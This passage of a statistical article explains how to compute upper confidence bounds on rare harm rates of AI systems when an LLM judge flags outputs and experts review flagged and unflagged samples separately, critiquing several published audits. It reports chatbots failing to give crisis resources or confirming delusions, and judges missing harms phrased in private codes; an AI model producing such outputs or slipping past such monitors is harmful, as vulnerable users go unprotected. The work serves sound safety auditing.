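# Upper confidence bounds for rare AI harm rates when flagged and unflagged outputs are reviewed separately

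## Flagged and unflagged reviews, and what an upper bound promises

An upper confidence bound on a harm rate is a number computed from a sample of reviewed outputs. If the audit were repeated many times, the bound should be at least as large as the true share of harmful outputs in a stated proportion of the audits, here 95%. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems need such a number because nobody can read everything a system writes. Harms such as a reply that endangers a suicidal user can also be so rare that an expert reads thousands of outputs without finding one.

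One way to audit for rare harms starts with an AI judge, a language model instructed to check every output and flag those that may be harmful. Experts then review a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones, and they confirm a few harms or none. The statistical problem is to combine the two samples into one upper bound on the system's overall harm rate.

### Why experts review both groups

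Rare harms matter because models answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 1,000,000 queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful answer. On average, it produces one harmful answer a day. The paper also reports a test of 313 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% got at least one.

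The obvious audit is a simple random sample, in which every output has the same chance of review. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000,000 outputs are harmful and that experts read 2,000. On average they would find 0.2 harmful outputs, and they would have an 82% chance of finding none. If only 10 outputs were harmful, that chance would be 98%. Finding none therefore does very little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate ten times lower.

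Reviewing only flagged outputs turns up far more harms per hour of expert time, but it measures the judge's precision (the share of flagged outputs that reviewers confirm) rather than the overall rate of harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), human reviewers checked flagged chatbot responses and found a precision of 88.4% for an LLM judge and 96.6% for a cascade of detectors. Those figures would be the same however many unflagged responses were harmful. A judge that flags only the ten most blatant harms in a million outputs has a precision of 100%, even if it misses a thousand others.

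So somebody has to read unflagged outputs as well. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports such a check on a validator that flags conversations in which a language model has probably mislabelled toxicity. Annotators read 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the validator had not flagged and found 11 labelling errors. That is 0.22%, yet the paper puts the residual error rate at 0.105%. The reported rate is probably lower because 200 of the 5,000 were drawn from conversations that the model predicted to be toxic, a larger share than such conversations have in the whole unflagged group, and had to be weighted down. Any audit that samples different groups at different rates needs this kind of correction.

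### Strata, weights and the harm rate

Survey statisticians call such groups strata. The flagged stratum, F, holds the outputs that the judge marked as possibly harmful, and the unflagged stratum, U, holds all the others. The weights $w_F$ and $w_U$ are the shares of all outputs that lie in each stratum. They sum to 1, and the auditor knows them exactly, because the judge has labelled every output. The harm rates within the strata, $p_F$ and $p_U$, are unknown. The harm rate of the whole system is

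$$\theta = w_F\,p_F + w_U\,p_U .$$

Experts review $n_F$ flagged and $n_U$ unflagged outputs and confirm $x_F$ and $x_U$ harms. Putting the observed shares in place of the unknown rates gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta = w_F\,\frac{x_F}{n_F} + w_U\,\frac{x_U}{n_U} .$$

If the samples are random and the reviewers make no mistakes, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, since more of the harm then lies in the large unflagged stratum where reviews are thin, but it does not push the estimate in one direction. The counts $x_F$ and $x_U$ follow binomial distributions, the distributions of the number of successes in independent trials with a fixed probability. (Experts who never read the same output twice produce counts with slightly less spread. The difference is small when they read a small part of each stratum.)

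*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum for any number of strata, formed from the judge's confidence score. It also models how often the judge is wrong within each stratum. When the flag itself defines the strata, the judge's error rates drop out of the formula and only the weights remain. The paper also has a different goal. It accepts a controlled bias to lower the average squared error, which is sensible for a best guess but risky for a safety limit.

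The weight per review, $w_F/n_F$ or $w_U/n_U$, is the amount that one confirmed harm in that stratum adds to the estimated harm rate. Judge sensitivity, $w_F p_F/\theta$, is the share of all harmful outputs that the judge flags. The auditor does not know this share, and two samples with three or four harms in them give only a rough estimate of it.

### The running example

A system has produced 1,000,000 outputs. The judge has flagged 1% of them, or 10,000, and experts have reviewed 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs. The weights are $w_F = 0.01$ and $w_U = 0.99$. One harm in the flagged sample adds 0.01/500 = 0.00002 to the estimate, and one harm in the unflagged sample adds 0.99/1,500 = 0.00066. Each flagged review represents 20 outputs and each unflagged review represents 660, so one unflagged harm counts 33 times as much as a flagged one.

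Three possible results of this audit will serve for comparing methods:

| Outcome | Flagged harms (of 500) | Unflagged harms (of 1,500) | Estimated harm rate | Harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.00006 (0.006%) | 60 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.00072 (0.072%) | 720 |

The single extra harm in Outcome C makes the estimate 12 times as large as in Outcome B. It also lowers the judge's estimated sensitivity from 100% to 60/720, about 8%. If one expert had drawn a different unflagged output, the audit would have moved from one outcome to the other. The estimate of zero in Outcome A isn't believable either. These are the reasons for publishing an upper bound beside the estimate, or in place of it.

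The stratified design does help reviewers find harmful outputs. If the system has 60 harmful outputs and the judge flags all of them, reviewing 500 flagged outputs should find three on average, while spreading the whole budget of 2,000 reviews evenly over all outputs should find 0.12.

### One-sided bounds and coverage

Formally, an upper bound is a rule, fixed before the audit, that assigns a number $B(x_F, x_U)$ to every pair of counts the reviewers could report. Its coverage is the probability, for given $p_F$ and $p_U$, that this number is at least $\theta$:

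$$C(p_F,p_U)=\sum_{x_F=0}^{n_F}\;\sum_{x_U=0}^{n_U}\Pr(x_F\mid p_F)\,\Pr(x_U\mid p_U)\;\mathbf{1}\big[B(x_F,x_U)\ge\theta\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the sum has 501 × 1,501 = 752,001 terms, few enough for a computer to add directly. This gives a bound's coverage at any chosen pair of harm rates without simulation.

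The 95% is how often the rule gives a bound of at least $\theta$ over repeated audits of the same outputs, with the same flags and fresh random samples. The harm rate $\theta$ is fixed across these audits, while the bound varies. Any one published bound either is at least $\theta$ or is not, so the 95% is not the probability that $\theta$ lies below it. Bayesian bounds do give such a probability, but they require a prior distribution for the harm rates.

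A bound is exact if its coverage is at least the stated level for all values of $p_F$ and $p_U$. A rule that always gives a bound of 100% has perfect coverage but is useless. A good rule gives low bounds while its coverage stays at or above the stated level, or falls only slightly below it. For a single sample, the usual benchmarks are the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact, and the Jeffreys bound, which is Bayesian and tends to be lower.

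Two strata are harder to handle than one because coverage depends on how the harm is divided between them as well as on $\theta$. Suppose a system has 200 harmful outputs among its million. If the judge flags all 200, then $p_F$ is 2% and the probability that the reviewers find nothing (Outcome A) is about 0.004%. If the judge misses all 200, that probability is 74%. A rule that gives an upper bound below 0.02%, the true rate, for Outcome A therefore fails in at least 74% of audits when the judge misses everything. Somebody who tested the rule only with good judges would think it sound, because Outcome A almost never occurs when the judge catches everything.

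A safety claim has the form "no more than this share of outputs is harmful", so it requires only an upper bound. If the true rate is lower than the audit suggests, the system is safer than its developer claimed and nobody is worse off for relying on the claim. A two-sided 95% interval also guards against overestimating the rate, which leaves only 2.5% for errors at the top and makes the upper limit higher. For example, if a single sample of 1,500 reviews contains no harm, the probability of that result at a true rate $p$ is $(1-p)^{1500}$, roughly $e^{-1500p}$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is 3.00/1,500, or 0.20%, which is the one-sided 95% bound. It falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 3.69/1,500, or 0.25%, which is the top of the two-sided interval. The first calculation is also the source of the "rule of three", by which auditors who find no harm in $n$ reviews quote an upper bound of $3/n$.

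### Published rates and what lay behind them

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit close to this design. It covers Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. The team took a random sample of 20,000 user conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. They counted a failure when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury and neither the chatbot nor a separate safety classifier supplied crisis resources. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. In September, one positive reading was enough to flag a conversation. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the team required three in December.

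The judge flagged 800 conversations. The safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed signs of risk in 80 and found 3 in which the chatbot had supplied no crisis resources. All 3 were from September and involved self-injury. The authors report the result as 3/800, or 0.38%.

This step of the audit left 19,200 unflagged conversations unread. To cover them, clinicians who could not see the judge's labels read a simple random sample of 600 from the full 20,000. Six showed signs of risk, and the chatbot had supplied resources in all six. With no failures in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.50%, on the failure rate. The judge had flagged only 11 of the 600 at the December threshold, so this was in effect a sample of the unflagged stratum.

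Stamatis and colleagues remark that 0.38% and 0.50% have the same order of magnitude. The percentages do, but the counts differ because 0.38% of 800 conversations is 3 and 0.50% of 20,000 is 100. The clinicians found 3 failures, and at 95% confidence their random sample rules out only totals above 100.

Stamatis and colleagues also give a narrower estimate of between 3 and about 5.5 failures. They divide the 3 failures by the judge's sensitivity, which was 6 out of 6 in the random sample, with a lower confidence limit of 54.1%. This assumes that the judge detects failures as reliably as it detects risky conversations in general. I would not rely on that assumption, because the judge and the chatbot can both miss the same indirect language. One user in the corpus referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the safety classifier missed, although the chatbot recognised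 the meaning. Stamatis and colleagues concede that some failures may be too rare for 600 reviews to detect, and their sample covers only users who had agreed to share data for research.

Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), relied much more on automated labels. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. This category includes conversations in which the assistant confirms a delusional belief. A small model first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, and a larger model rated the rest. The researchers used human labels to validate the two models but not to calculate the 0.076% figure.

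In validation, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so it removed roughly one in ten before they could be counted. The published intervals account for the number of conversations but not for this loss. For reality distortion that users had visibly accepted, Sharma and colleagues give a rate of 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. If the screen lost a tenth of these conversations too, the corrected rate is about 0.053%, above the top of the interval. With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is tiny, and the remaining error comes from the judge's misses. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for such cases are probably too low.

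Other published rates come with less information. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably, and that achieving useful recall (sensitivity) means accepting some false positives. It published no sample size, interval or review of unflagged traffic for this rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a sounder design for a content platform, with probability sampling and regular checks of LLM labels against expert labels, but the platform keeps the absolute rates confidential.

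### Can the judge's own rate serve as an upper bound?

If a judge errs on the side of caution, the share of outputs it flags might serve as an upper bound on the harm rate, with no need to review unflagged outputs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SARSteer*. They developed a defence for language models that take audio input, and used an LLM judge to measure how often the models still gave harmful answers to harmful requests. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 183 of the judge's 226 "unsafe" verdicts, and found 3 unsafe responses among the 274 it had called safe. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge's bias is "strictly one-sided" and that their judge-based rates are "upper bounds".

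The three misses already contradict the word "strictly". The judge did overstate the rate in this sample, at 45.2% against 37.2% by the human labels, because 43 false alarms outweighed 3 misses. But whether it overstates the rate depends on the share of responses it flags. If 19% of flagged responses are false alarms and 1.1% of responses judged safe are misses, as in the sample, the judge's rate is too low whenever it flags fewer than about 5.4% of responses. Several of the paper's results are in that range. On AdvBench-audio, a set of 520 spoken harmful requests, the judge's rate with the defence in place is 0.58% for one model and 0.00% for another. Under the same assumptions, a judge's rate of 0.58% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.6%.

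These proportions may not carry over to an easy set of requests, where the models refuse nearly everything and the judge has little to miss. We also can't assume that the judge's error rates carry over. In the sample, it wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe responses and missed 1.6% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would overstate any true rate below about 89%, and it would be very unlikely to report only 0.58% on a set of mostly safe responses.

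The 500 labels don't settle the question for low rates, which are the rates that matter in an audit of rare harms. The miss share is also uncertain. If the 274 responses were a simple random sample, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on it would be about 2.8%. We can assess the 0.00% result without assuming anything about proportions. A judge that flags nothing raises no false alarms, so a single missed harm among the 520 responses would put the true rate above the supposed upper bound.

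## Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys bounds on a single sample and on pooled reviews

An auditor could compute a pooled bound by ignoring the flags and treating the 2,000 reviewed outputs in the running example as one sample. This requires only the standard methods for a single count, which also serve as baselines for methods that use the strata. Even though experts read one in 20 flagged outputs and only one in 660 unflagged ones, the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound is valid under a weak assumption about the judge, but it can be far higher than necessary.

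### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose that experts review a simple random sample of $n$ outputs and confirm $x$ harms, and that the unknown harm rate is $p$. The bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 comes from testing every possible value of $p$. A candidate value fails the test if it gives a probability of 5% or less to a count of $x$ or lower. The upper bound is the value at which candidates begin to fail, so it solves

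$$\Pr(X\le x\mid p)=\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

If experts find three harms in 2,000 reviews, the upper bound is the harm rate at which they would find three or fewer in 5% of such audits. That rate is 0.387%. At a rate of 0.3%, they would find six harms on average and three or fewer in about 15% of audits, so 0.3% is below the bound. At 0.4%, they would find three or fewer in only 4.2% of audits, so 0.4% is above it.

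*Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) uses this link with testing to prove that the bound is exact. The bound is too low only when the test rejects the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of audits, whatever the true rate is.

The equation can also be solved with the beta distribution. We can model each reviewed output as a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, with the output harmful if its number is below $p$. At most $x$ outputs are harmful exactly when the $(x+1)$-th smallest of the $n$ numbers is at least $p$. That number follows a Beta($x+1$, $n-x$) distribution, so the bound is its 95th percentile. In R, this is `qbeta(0.95, x+1, n-x)`. Code can be checked against Scholz's value of 1.212% for 12 harms in 1,600 reviews.

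With no harms in $n$ reviews, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3.00/n$, which is the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 reviews without a harm to claim a harm rate of at most 0.1%, and about 300,000 to claim at most 10 per million. Scholz also examines the more optimistic practice of assuming that the next output would have been harmful and reporting $1/(n+1)$. As an upper bound, that number has a confidence level of only about 63%.

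Actual coverage is often well above 95%. With 2,000 reviews, the lowest bound the method can give is 0.150%, so the bound can't fail if the true rate is below that. If the true rate is just above 0.150%, the bound fails whenever experts find no harms, and coverage drops to 95%. As the true rate rises, finding no harms becomes less likely and coverage climbs to 99.1%. It drops to 95% again just above 0.237%, the bound when experts find one harm. Scholz plots this saw-tooth pattern for a sample of ten.

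An exact 95% upper bound cannot be lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound unless it sometimes falls when the count rises. Suppose a rule never falls as the count rises but gives a smaller value than Clopper-Pearson for some count $x$. If the true rate is between the two values, the rule's bound is too low for every count up to $x$. Those counts have a combined probability above 5% at that rate, so the rule is not an exact 95% bound.

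### The Jeffreys and mid-P bounds

The Jeffreys bound starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each harm rate is before the audit. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which gives the most weight to rates near 0 and 1. After $x$ harms in $n$ reviews, it becomes Beta($x+1/2$, $n-x+1/2$), and the bound is the 95th percentile of that distribution. The first parameter is a half smaller than in Clopper-Pearson and the second is a half larger, so the Jeffreys bound is always lower when $x$ is less than $n$.

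When the experts find no harms in $n$ outputs, the 95% Jeffreys upper bound is about $1.92/n$. (For large $n$, $n$ times a Beta(1/2, $n+1/2$) variable behaves like half the square of a standard normal variable, and the 95th percentile of that square is 3.84.) If the true rate is just above $1.92/n$, the experts find no harms with probability $e^{-1.92}$, or 14.7%, and the bound is then too low, so its coverage at that rate is about 85%. The next two dips in coverage are shallower, to about 90% just above $3.91/n$, the bound for one harm, and about 91% just above $5.54/n$, the bound for two.

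The mid-P bound lies between Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys in the running example. It changes the Clopper-Pearson test by counting only half the probability of the observed count:

$$\Pr(X<x\mid p)+\tfrac12\Pr(X=x\mid p)=0.05 .$$

With no harms this becomes $(1-p)^n=0.10$, which gives a bound of about $2.30/n$. Just above that rate the coverage is 90%.

The difference matters most when experts find no harms. To support a limit of 0.1% in that case, a developer needs 2,995 reviews under Clopper-Pearson, 2,302 under mid-P and about 1,920 under Jeffreys. In the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues, Jeffreys would have lowered the limit from 0.50% to 0.32%, or from 100 failures to 64. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for the extra interval length and sample size that exact intervals require.

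If harm rates varied from system to system according to the Jeffreys prior, the Jeffreys bound would be at or above the true rate in exactly 95% of audits, because its perfect coverage at rates below $1.92/n$ would offset coverage below 95% at some higher rates. This is an argument for using the lower Jeffreys bound instead of Clopper-Pearson, but the users of a particular system gain nothing from perfect coverage at rates other than that system's own.

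If a rule gives an upper bound below $3.00/n$ for a sample with no harms, its coverage must be below 95% at rates between that bound and $3.00/n$, because the probability of finding no harms at those rates is above 5%. Scholz prefers the conservative Clopper-Pearson bound for accidents and other rare events, and treats any excess coverage as an additional precaution. I think that is right for a claim that rests on a sample with no harms.

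### Evidence on one-sided coverage

In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott (2009) compared ten methods by calculating the coverage of their 95% bounds for samples of 30 at true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. Their plots are for lower bounds, but subtracting a lower bound on the share of harmless outputs from 1 gives an upper bound on the share of harmful ones. Their results for proportions near 1 therefore apply to upper bounds on rare harms.

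Clopper-Pearson coverage never fell below 95% and was 100% for harm rates up to 9.5%. Its bounds were also much farther from the true rate on average than those of the better approximate methods. Jeffreys coverage had large downward spikes near both ends of the range, consistent with the 85% calculated above.

Three of the methods correct explicitly for skewness, the lopsided shape of the distribution of counts when harms are rare. Hall's method had large downward spikes in coverage near both ends of the range, as Jeffreys did. Cai's method, from his 2004 paper *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions*, and Liu and Kott's own method stayed close to 95% over most of the range. But in Liu and Kott's calculations, coverage fell as low as 88% for Cai's method and 90.1% for theirs. Cai's lowest point came just before the region where coverage is 100%, in the part of the range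 where an auditor of rare harms works.

Liu and Kott rate mid-P as one of the better methods for rates below 20%, but their version differs from the equation above. They average two beta percentiles. Because this average is undefined at zero harms, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound in that case, which removes the dip in coverage to 90%. An auditor who solves the mid-P equation at zero harms gets a smaller upper bound than the one Liu and Kott tested.

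More reviews move the dips in coverage to lower harm rates but do not remove them, because when harms are rare, coverage depends almost entirely on $np$, the average number of harms in a sample. The deepest Jeffreys dip is at a harm rate of about 6% with 30 reviews, a tiny sample for an AI audit, and at 0.096% with 2,000. Coverage falls to about 85% in both cases.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, which is based on a normal approximation, for small samples, but this advice concerns two-sided intervals. As Liu and Kott explain, a two-sided interval can miss too often on one side and still have about the right overall coverage because it misses too rarely on the other. In their plots, for example, Wilson lower bounds have too little coverage for small proportions and too much for large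 ones. For a rare harm, this means the lower bound fails too often and the upper bound fails too rarely.

A shorter two-sided interval can have a higher upper limit. *Exact Confidence Bounds in Discrete Models* (Dümbgen, 2021) compares two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals with those of Sterne, who built his from the most probable counts. It uses the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial for rare events. With three events, Sterne's interval for the expected number runs from 0.82 to 8.81 and Clopper-Pearson's from 0.62 to 8.77. Sterne's is shorter only because its lower limit is higher, so it is the worse choice for someone who needs an upper limit on harm.

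The coverage error of a one-sided bound can shrink slowly as the sample size $n$ grows. Chen and Liu state in *Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order one-sided coverage precision* that many existing methods have coverage errors that shrink in proportion to $1/n^2$ for two-sided intervals but only $1/\sqrt n$ for one-sided ones. Quadrupling the sample would then divide the two-sided error by 16 and the one-sided error by two.

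### Pooling the flagged and unflagged reviews

For the three outcomes of the running example, the pooled counts are 0, 3 and 4 harms in 2,000 reviews. The single-sample formulas give these bounds:

| Outcome | Estimated harm rate | Clopper-Pearson | Mid-P | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.150% | 0.115% | 0.096% |
| B | 0.006% | 0.387% | 0.358% | 0.351% |
| C | 0.072% | 0.457% | 0.428% | 0.422% |

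The formulas assume that every reviewed output had the same probability of being harmful. Here 500 of them had probability $p_F$ and 1,500 had probability $p_U$. The average over all the reviews is

$$\bar p=\frac{n_F\,p_F+n_U\,p_U}{n_F+n_U}=0.25\,p_F+0.75\,p_U ,$$

while the harm rate of the system is $\theta=0.01\,p_F+0.99\,p_U$. A proof that the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound is valid has to show that $\bar p$ is at least $\theta$, and that the bound is at least $\bar p$ in 95% of audits even though the probabilities are unequal.

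Write $s=n_F/(n_F+n_U)$ for the flagged share of the reviews. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\bar p-\theta=(s-w_F)(p_F-p_U).$$

This is zero or positive if the audit over-samples flagged outputs ($s\ge w_F$) and flagged outputs are at least as harmful as unflagged ones ($p_F\ge p_U$). The auditor controls the first condition, which holds easily with $s=25\%$ and $w_F=1\%$, but the second is an assumption about the judge.

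Let $X$ be the number of harms found in all $n$ reviews, and let $Y$ be a binomial count with $n$ trials, each with probability $\bar p$. The Clopper-Pearson bound is below $\bar p$ only when $X\le k$, where $k$ is the largest count for which $\Pr(Y\le k)$ is below 5%. (If there is no such count, the bound is never below $\bar p$.) We need to show that $\Pr(X\le k)$ is also below 5%.

Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, supplies the key step. He showed that, for a given average, the number of successes varies most when all trials have the same probability. Equal probabilities also make very low counts more likely, and those are the counts that cause an upper bound to fail. In the form that Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give, the inequality is

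$$\Pr(X\le k)\le\Pr(Y\le k)\quad\text{whenever } k\le n\bar p-1 .$$

Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires $k$ to be at most $n\bar p-1$. Wiklund (2023) proves in *Another look at binomial and related distributions exceeding values close to their centre* that a binomial count is at or below its average with probability at least 1/4, provided that the average is at most $n-1$. Since $\Pr(Y\le k)$ is below 5%, $k$ must be less than $\lfloor n\bar p\rfloor$, and hence at most $n\bar p-1$. The inequality therefore applies, and the bound is below $\bar p$ in fewer than 5% of audits. Since $\theta\le\bar p$, the bound is also below $\theta$ in fewer than 5% of audits.

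The proof works for any confidence level above 75%. It also covers experts who never read the same output twice, because their count has the same distribution as a sum of independent trials with unequal probabilities. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) describes one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds as "not completely robust" to unequal probabilities. For a 95% upper bound, the exceptions can only occur when the average rate is above $1-1/n$, or 99.95% here, so they don't affect audits of rare harms. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives one-sided bounds for unequal trials that hold at every confidence level.

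The assumption $p_F\ge p_U$ is weak. It holds exactly when the judge's sensitivity is at least $w_F$, which here means that the judge flags at least 1% of the harmful outputs. A judge that flagged outputs at random would do that on average. Outcome B also provides some evidence for the assumption. If the two strata had equal harm rates, the chance of all three harms turning up among the flagged reviews would be about 1.6%. Outcome A provides no such evidence, because a clean sample does not show where the undiscovered harms are.

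If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the judge flags none of the harmful outputs and the true rate is just above 0.150%. Only the 1,500 unflagged reviews can then reveal a harm, and they reveal none in 10.3% of audits, so coverage is below 90%. The judge is unlikely to miss every harmful output if the harms are varied, but more likely to if nearly all of them are of one kind that it doesn't detect, such as requests in a private code.

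The pooled Jeffreys bound has no such guarantee, even with a useful judge. If the strata have equal harm rates, the pooled count is binomial, and coverage falls to 85% when the true harm rate is just above 0.096%. The 0.096% bound in Outcome A is therefore less reliable than the 0.150% bound beside it.

Pooling inflates the bound most when the judge is good. If the judge flags every harmful output, the pooled bound applies to $\bar p$, which is 25 times $\theta$, the rate of interest. In Outcome B the estimate is 60 harmful outputs per million, and the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound is about 3,870 per million, about 65 times the estimate. The three flagged harms raised the bound by about 2,375 per million from its value in Outcome A, although they represent only 60 outputs per million. Pooling also hides most of the difference between Outcomes B and C, since the estimate rises twelvefold from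 B to C but the bound rises by less than a fifth.

Among exact bounds that use only the total count and never fall as it rises, none is lower than Clopper-Pearson. Such a bound must hold even if the strata have equal harm rates, and in that case the total is a binomial count with rate $\theta$, for which Clopper-Pearson is the lowest bound of this kind. To get an exact bound below 0.387% in Outcome B, the auditor has to use the fact that all three harms came from the flagged stratum.

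## The lowest valid bound when reviewers confirm no harm

When experts confirm no harm in either sample, as in Outcome A, a short formula gives the lowest valid bound. In the running example, it is 0.198%, or 1,975 harmful outputs per million. This is higher than the pooled bound of 0.150% because it assumes nothing about the judge, whereas the pooled bound assumes that flagged outputs are at least as harmful as unflagged ones. Stronger assumptions can lower the bound to 0.012% or less, so the bound an auditor may publish after a clean audit depends mostly on which assumptions the auditor can justify.

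### The worst division of harm

If the harm rates in the two strata are $p_F$ and $p_U$, experts find nothing with probability $(1-p_F)^{n_F}(1-p_U)^{n_U}$. A clean result counts against any pair of rates that makes this probability less than 5%, just as the Clopper-Pearson test rejects a single rate. The bound is the highest overall harm rate among the pairs that remain:

$$\theta_{\max}=\max\big\{\,w_F\,p_F+w_U\,p_U \;:\; (1-p_F)^{n_F}(1-p_U)^{n_U}\ge 0.05\,\big\}.$$

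For small rates, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, and the constraint becomes

$$n_F\,p_F+n_U\,p_U\le\ln 20\approx 3.00 .$$

The left side is the number of harms that experts would find on average. The worst case therefore has three expected harms to divide between the samples. Each one placed in the flagged sample adds $w_F/n_F$ to the overall rate, which is 0.00002 here, and each one placed in the unflagged sample adds $w_U/n_U$, which is 0.00066. The overall rate is highest when all three go to the stratum with the larger weight per review:

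$$\theta_{\max}\approx 3.00\times\max\!\left(\frac{w_F}{n_F},\,\frac{w_U}{n_U}\right).$$

This gives 3.00 × 0.00066 = 0.198%. Without the approximation, the bound is $w_U(1-0.05^{1/1500})$, or 0.1975%. The whole amount comes from the unflagged stratum, so the worst case is a judge that has missed every harmful output. (If the two weights per review are nearly equal, the exact maximum spreads the harm over both strata.)

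*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) obtains the same formula for software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers test this software on simulated emergencies. If any test fails, they correct the software and retest it, so the final result always has zero failures. They ran 5,000 such tests at the Sizewell B power station in England. The classes of emergency correspond to strata, and the weight of a class is its share of real emergencies.

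One of their examples has 3,000 tests, of which only 6 belong to a class that makes up 0.2% of emergencies. If that class's share rose to 10.2%, the 95% bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.10% to 4.0%, because 6 tests would then represent a tenth of all emergencies. The approximate formula gives 5.1% instead of 4.0%. It always overestimates the bound, since $e^{-np}$ is never less than $(1-p)^n$, but the error is large only when the decisive stratum has very few tests.

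### Why no valid bound is lower

Suppose a rule gives a bound $B$ below $\theta_{\max}$ for a clean audit. If we lower the worst-case rates slightly, the overall harm rate is still above $B$ but the probability of a clean audit rises above 5%, so the rule fails too often at those rates.

This proof places no condition on the bounds that the rule gives for other outcomes. Clopper-Pearson is the lowest exact bound only among rules that never fall as the count rises, but at zero harms that restriction is unnecessary. A valid rule can reach $\theta_{\max}$ by reporting it after a clean audit and 100% after any other. Its bound is below the true rate only if the audit is clean and the true rate is above $\theta_{\max}$, and at such rates fewer than 5% of audits are clean. An auditor who confirms a harm will want a bound below 100%, which requires an ordering of the possible outcomes.

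Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives a short proof of the general result that any ranking of the possible outcomes has a single tightest limit that respects it. For example, suppose a machine works only if both of its components work, and one component has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. The tightest 90% lower limit on the machine's reliability is $0.1^{1/6} \approx 0.681$. As in the audit, the worst case is when all the unreliability is in the component with fewer tests.

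Li's main concern is that a computer search for the worst case may stop too early. If it stopped at the candidate in which both components are 85% reliable, it would report a reliability of at least 0.7225, and this procedure's coverage would be at most 88.7% instead of 90%. An auditor makes the same mistake by computing the bound for a plausible division of harm between flagged and unflagged outputs instead of the worst one.

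Adding separate bounds is the opposite mistake. Weighting and summing 97.5% Clopper-Pearson bounds for each stratum gives a valid bound of 0.25% in the running example, but this is about a quarter higher than necessary because it uses the highest plausible harm rate for both strata at once. In Li's example, the corresponding shortcut lowers the reliability limit from 0.681 to 0.417.

### Flagged reviews do little for an untrusted judge

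The bound would still be 0.198% if experts had reviewed only 16 flagged outputs instead of 500. Bishop and Povyakalo call such surplus tests "discarded" because they do not fit the mix of cases that occurs in operation. But if experts reviewed no flagged outputs, all of them could be harmful, and the bound would be 1.2%.

Without an assumption about the judge, moving reviews from unflagged to flagged outputs therefore raises the bound. With 1,000 reviews in each stratum, the bound is 0.296%. Dividing the 2,000 reviews in proportion to stratum size, with 20 flagged and 1,980 unflagged, gives the lowest bound, 0.150%. A simple random sample of 2,000 gives the same bound.

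However the experts divide their reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs, a clean audit can't give a valid 95% upper bound below 0.150%. The two strata might have equal harm rates, and if both rates were just below 0.150%, more than 5% of audits would be clean under any division. Using an untrusted judge to flag outputs therefore can't lower the bound from a clean audit. Auditors who over-sample flagged outputs accept a higher bound in exchange for a better chance of finding harms if the judge turns out to be good.

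### What an assumption about the judge buys

Suppose that the auditor can justify assuming that flagged outputs are at least $r$ times as harmful as unflagged ones, so that $p_F\ge r\,p_U$. The worst case then has $p_F=r\,p_U$, and the bound becomes

$$\theta_{\max}\approx 3.00\times\frac{r\,w_F+w_U}{r\,n_F+n_U}.$$

This holds as long as the unflagged stratum has the larger weight per review. The assumption is the same as a minimum for the judge's sensitivity, $s=r\,w_F/(r\,w_F+w_U)$. With 1% of outputs flagged, $r=1$ corresponds to a sensitivity of 1%, $r=10$ to 9% and $r=100$ to 50%. Written in terms of sensitivity, the bound is

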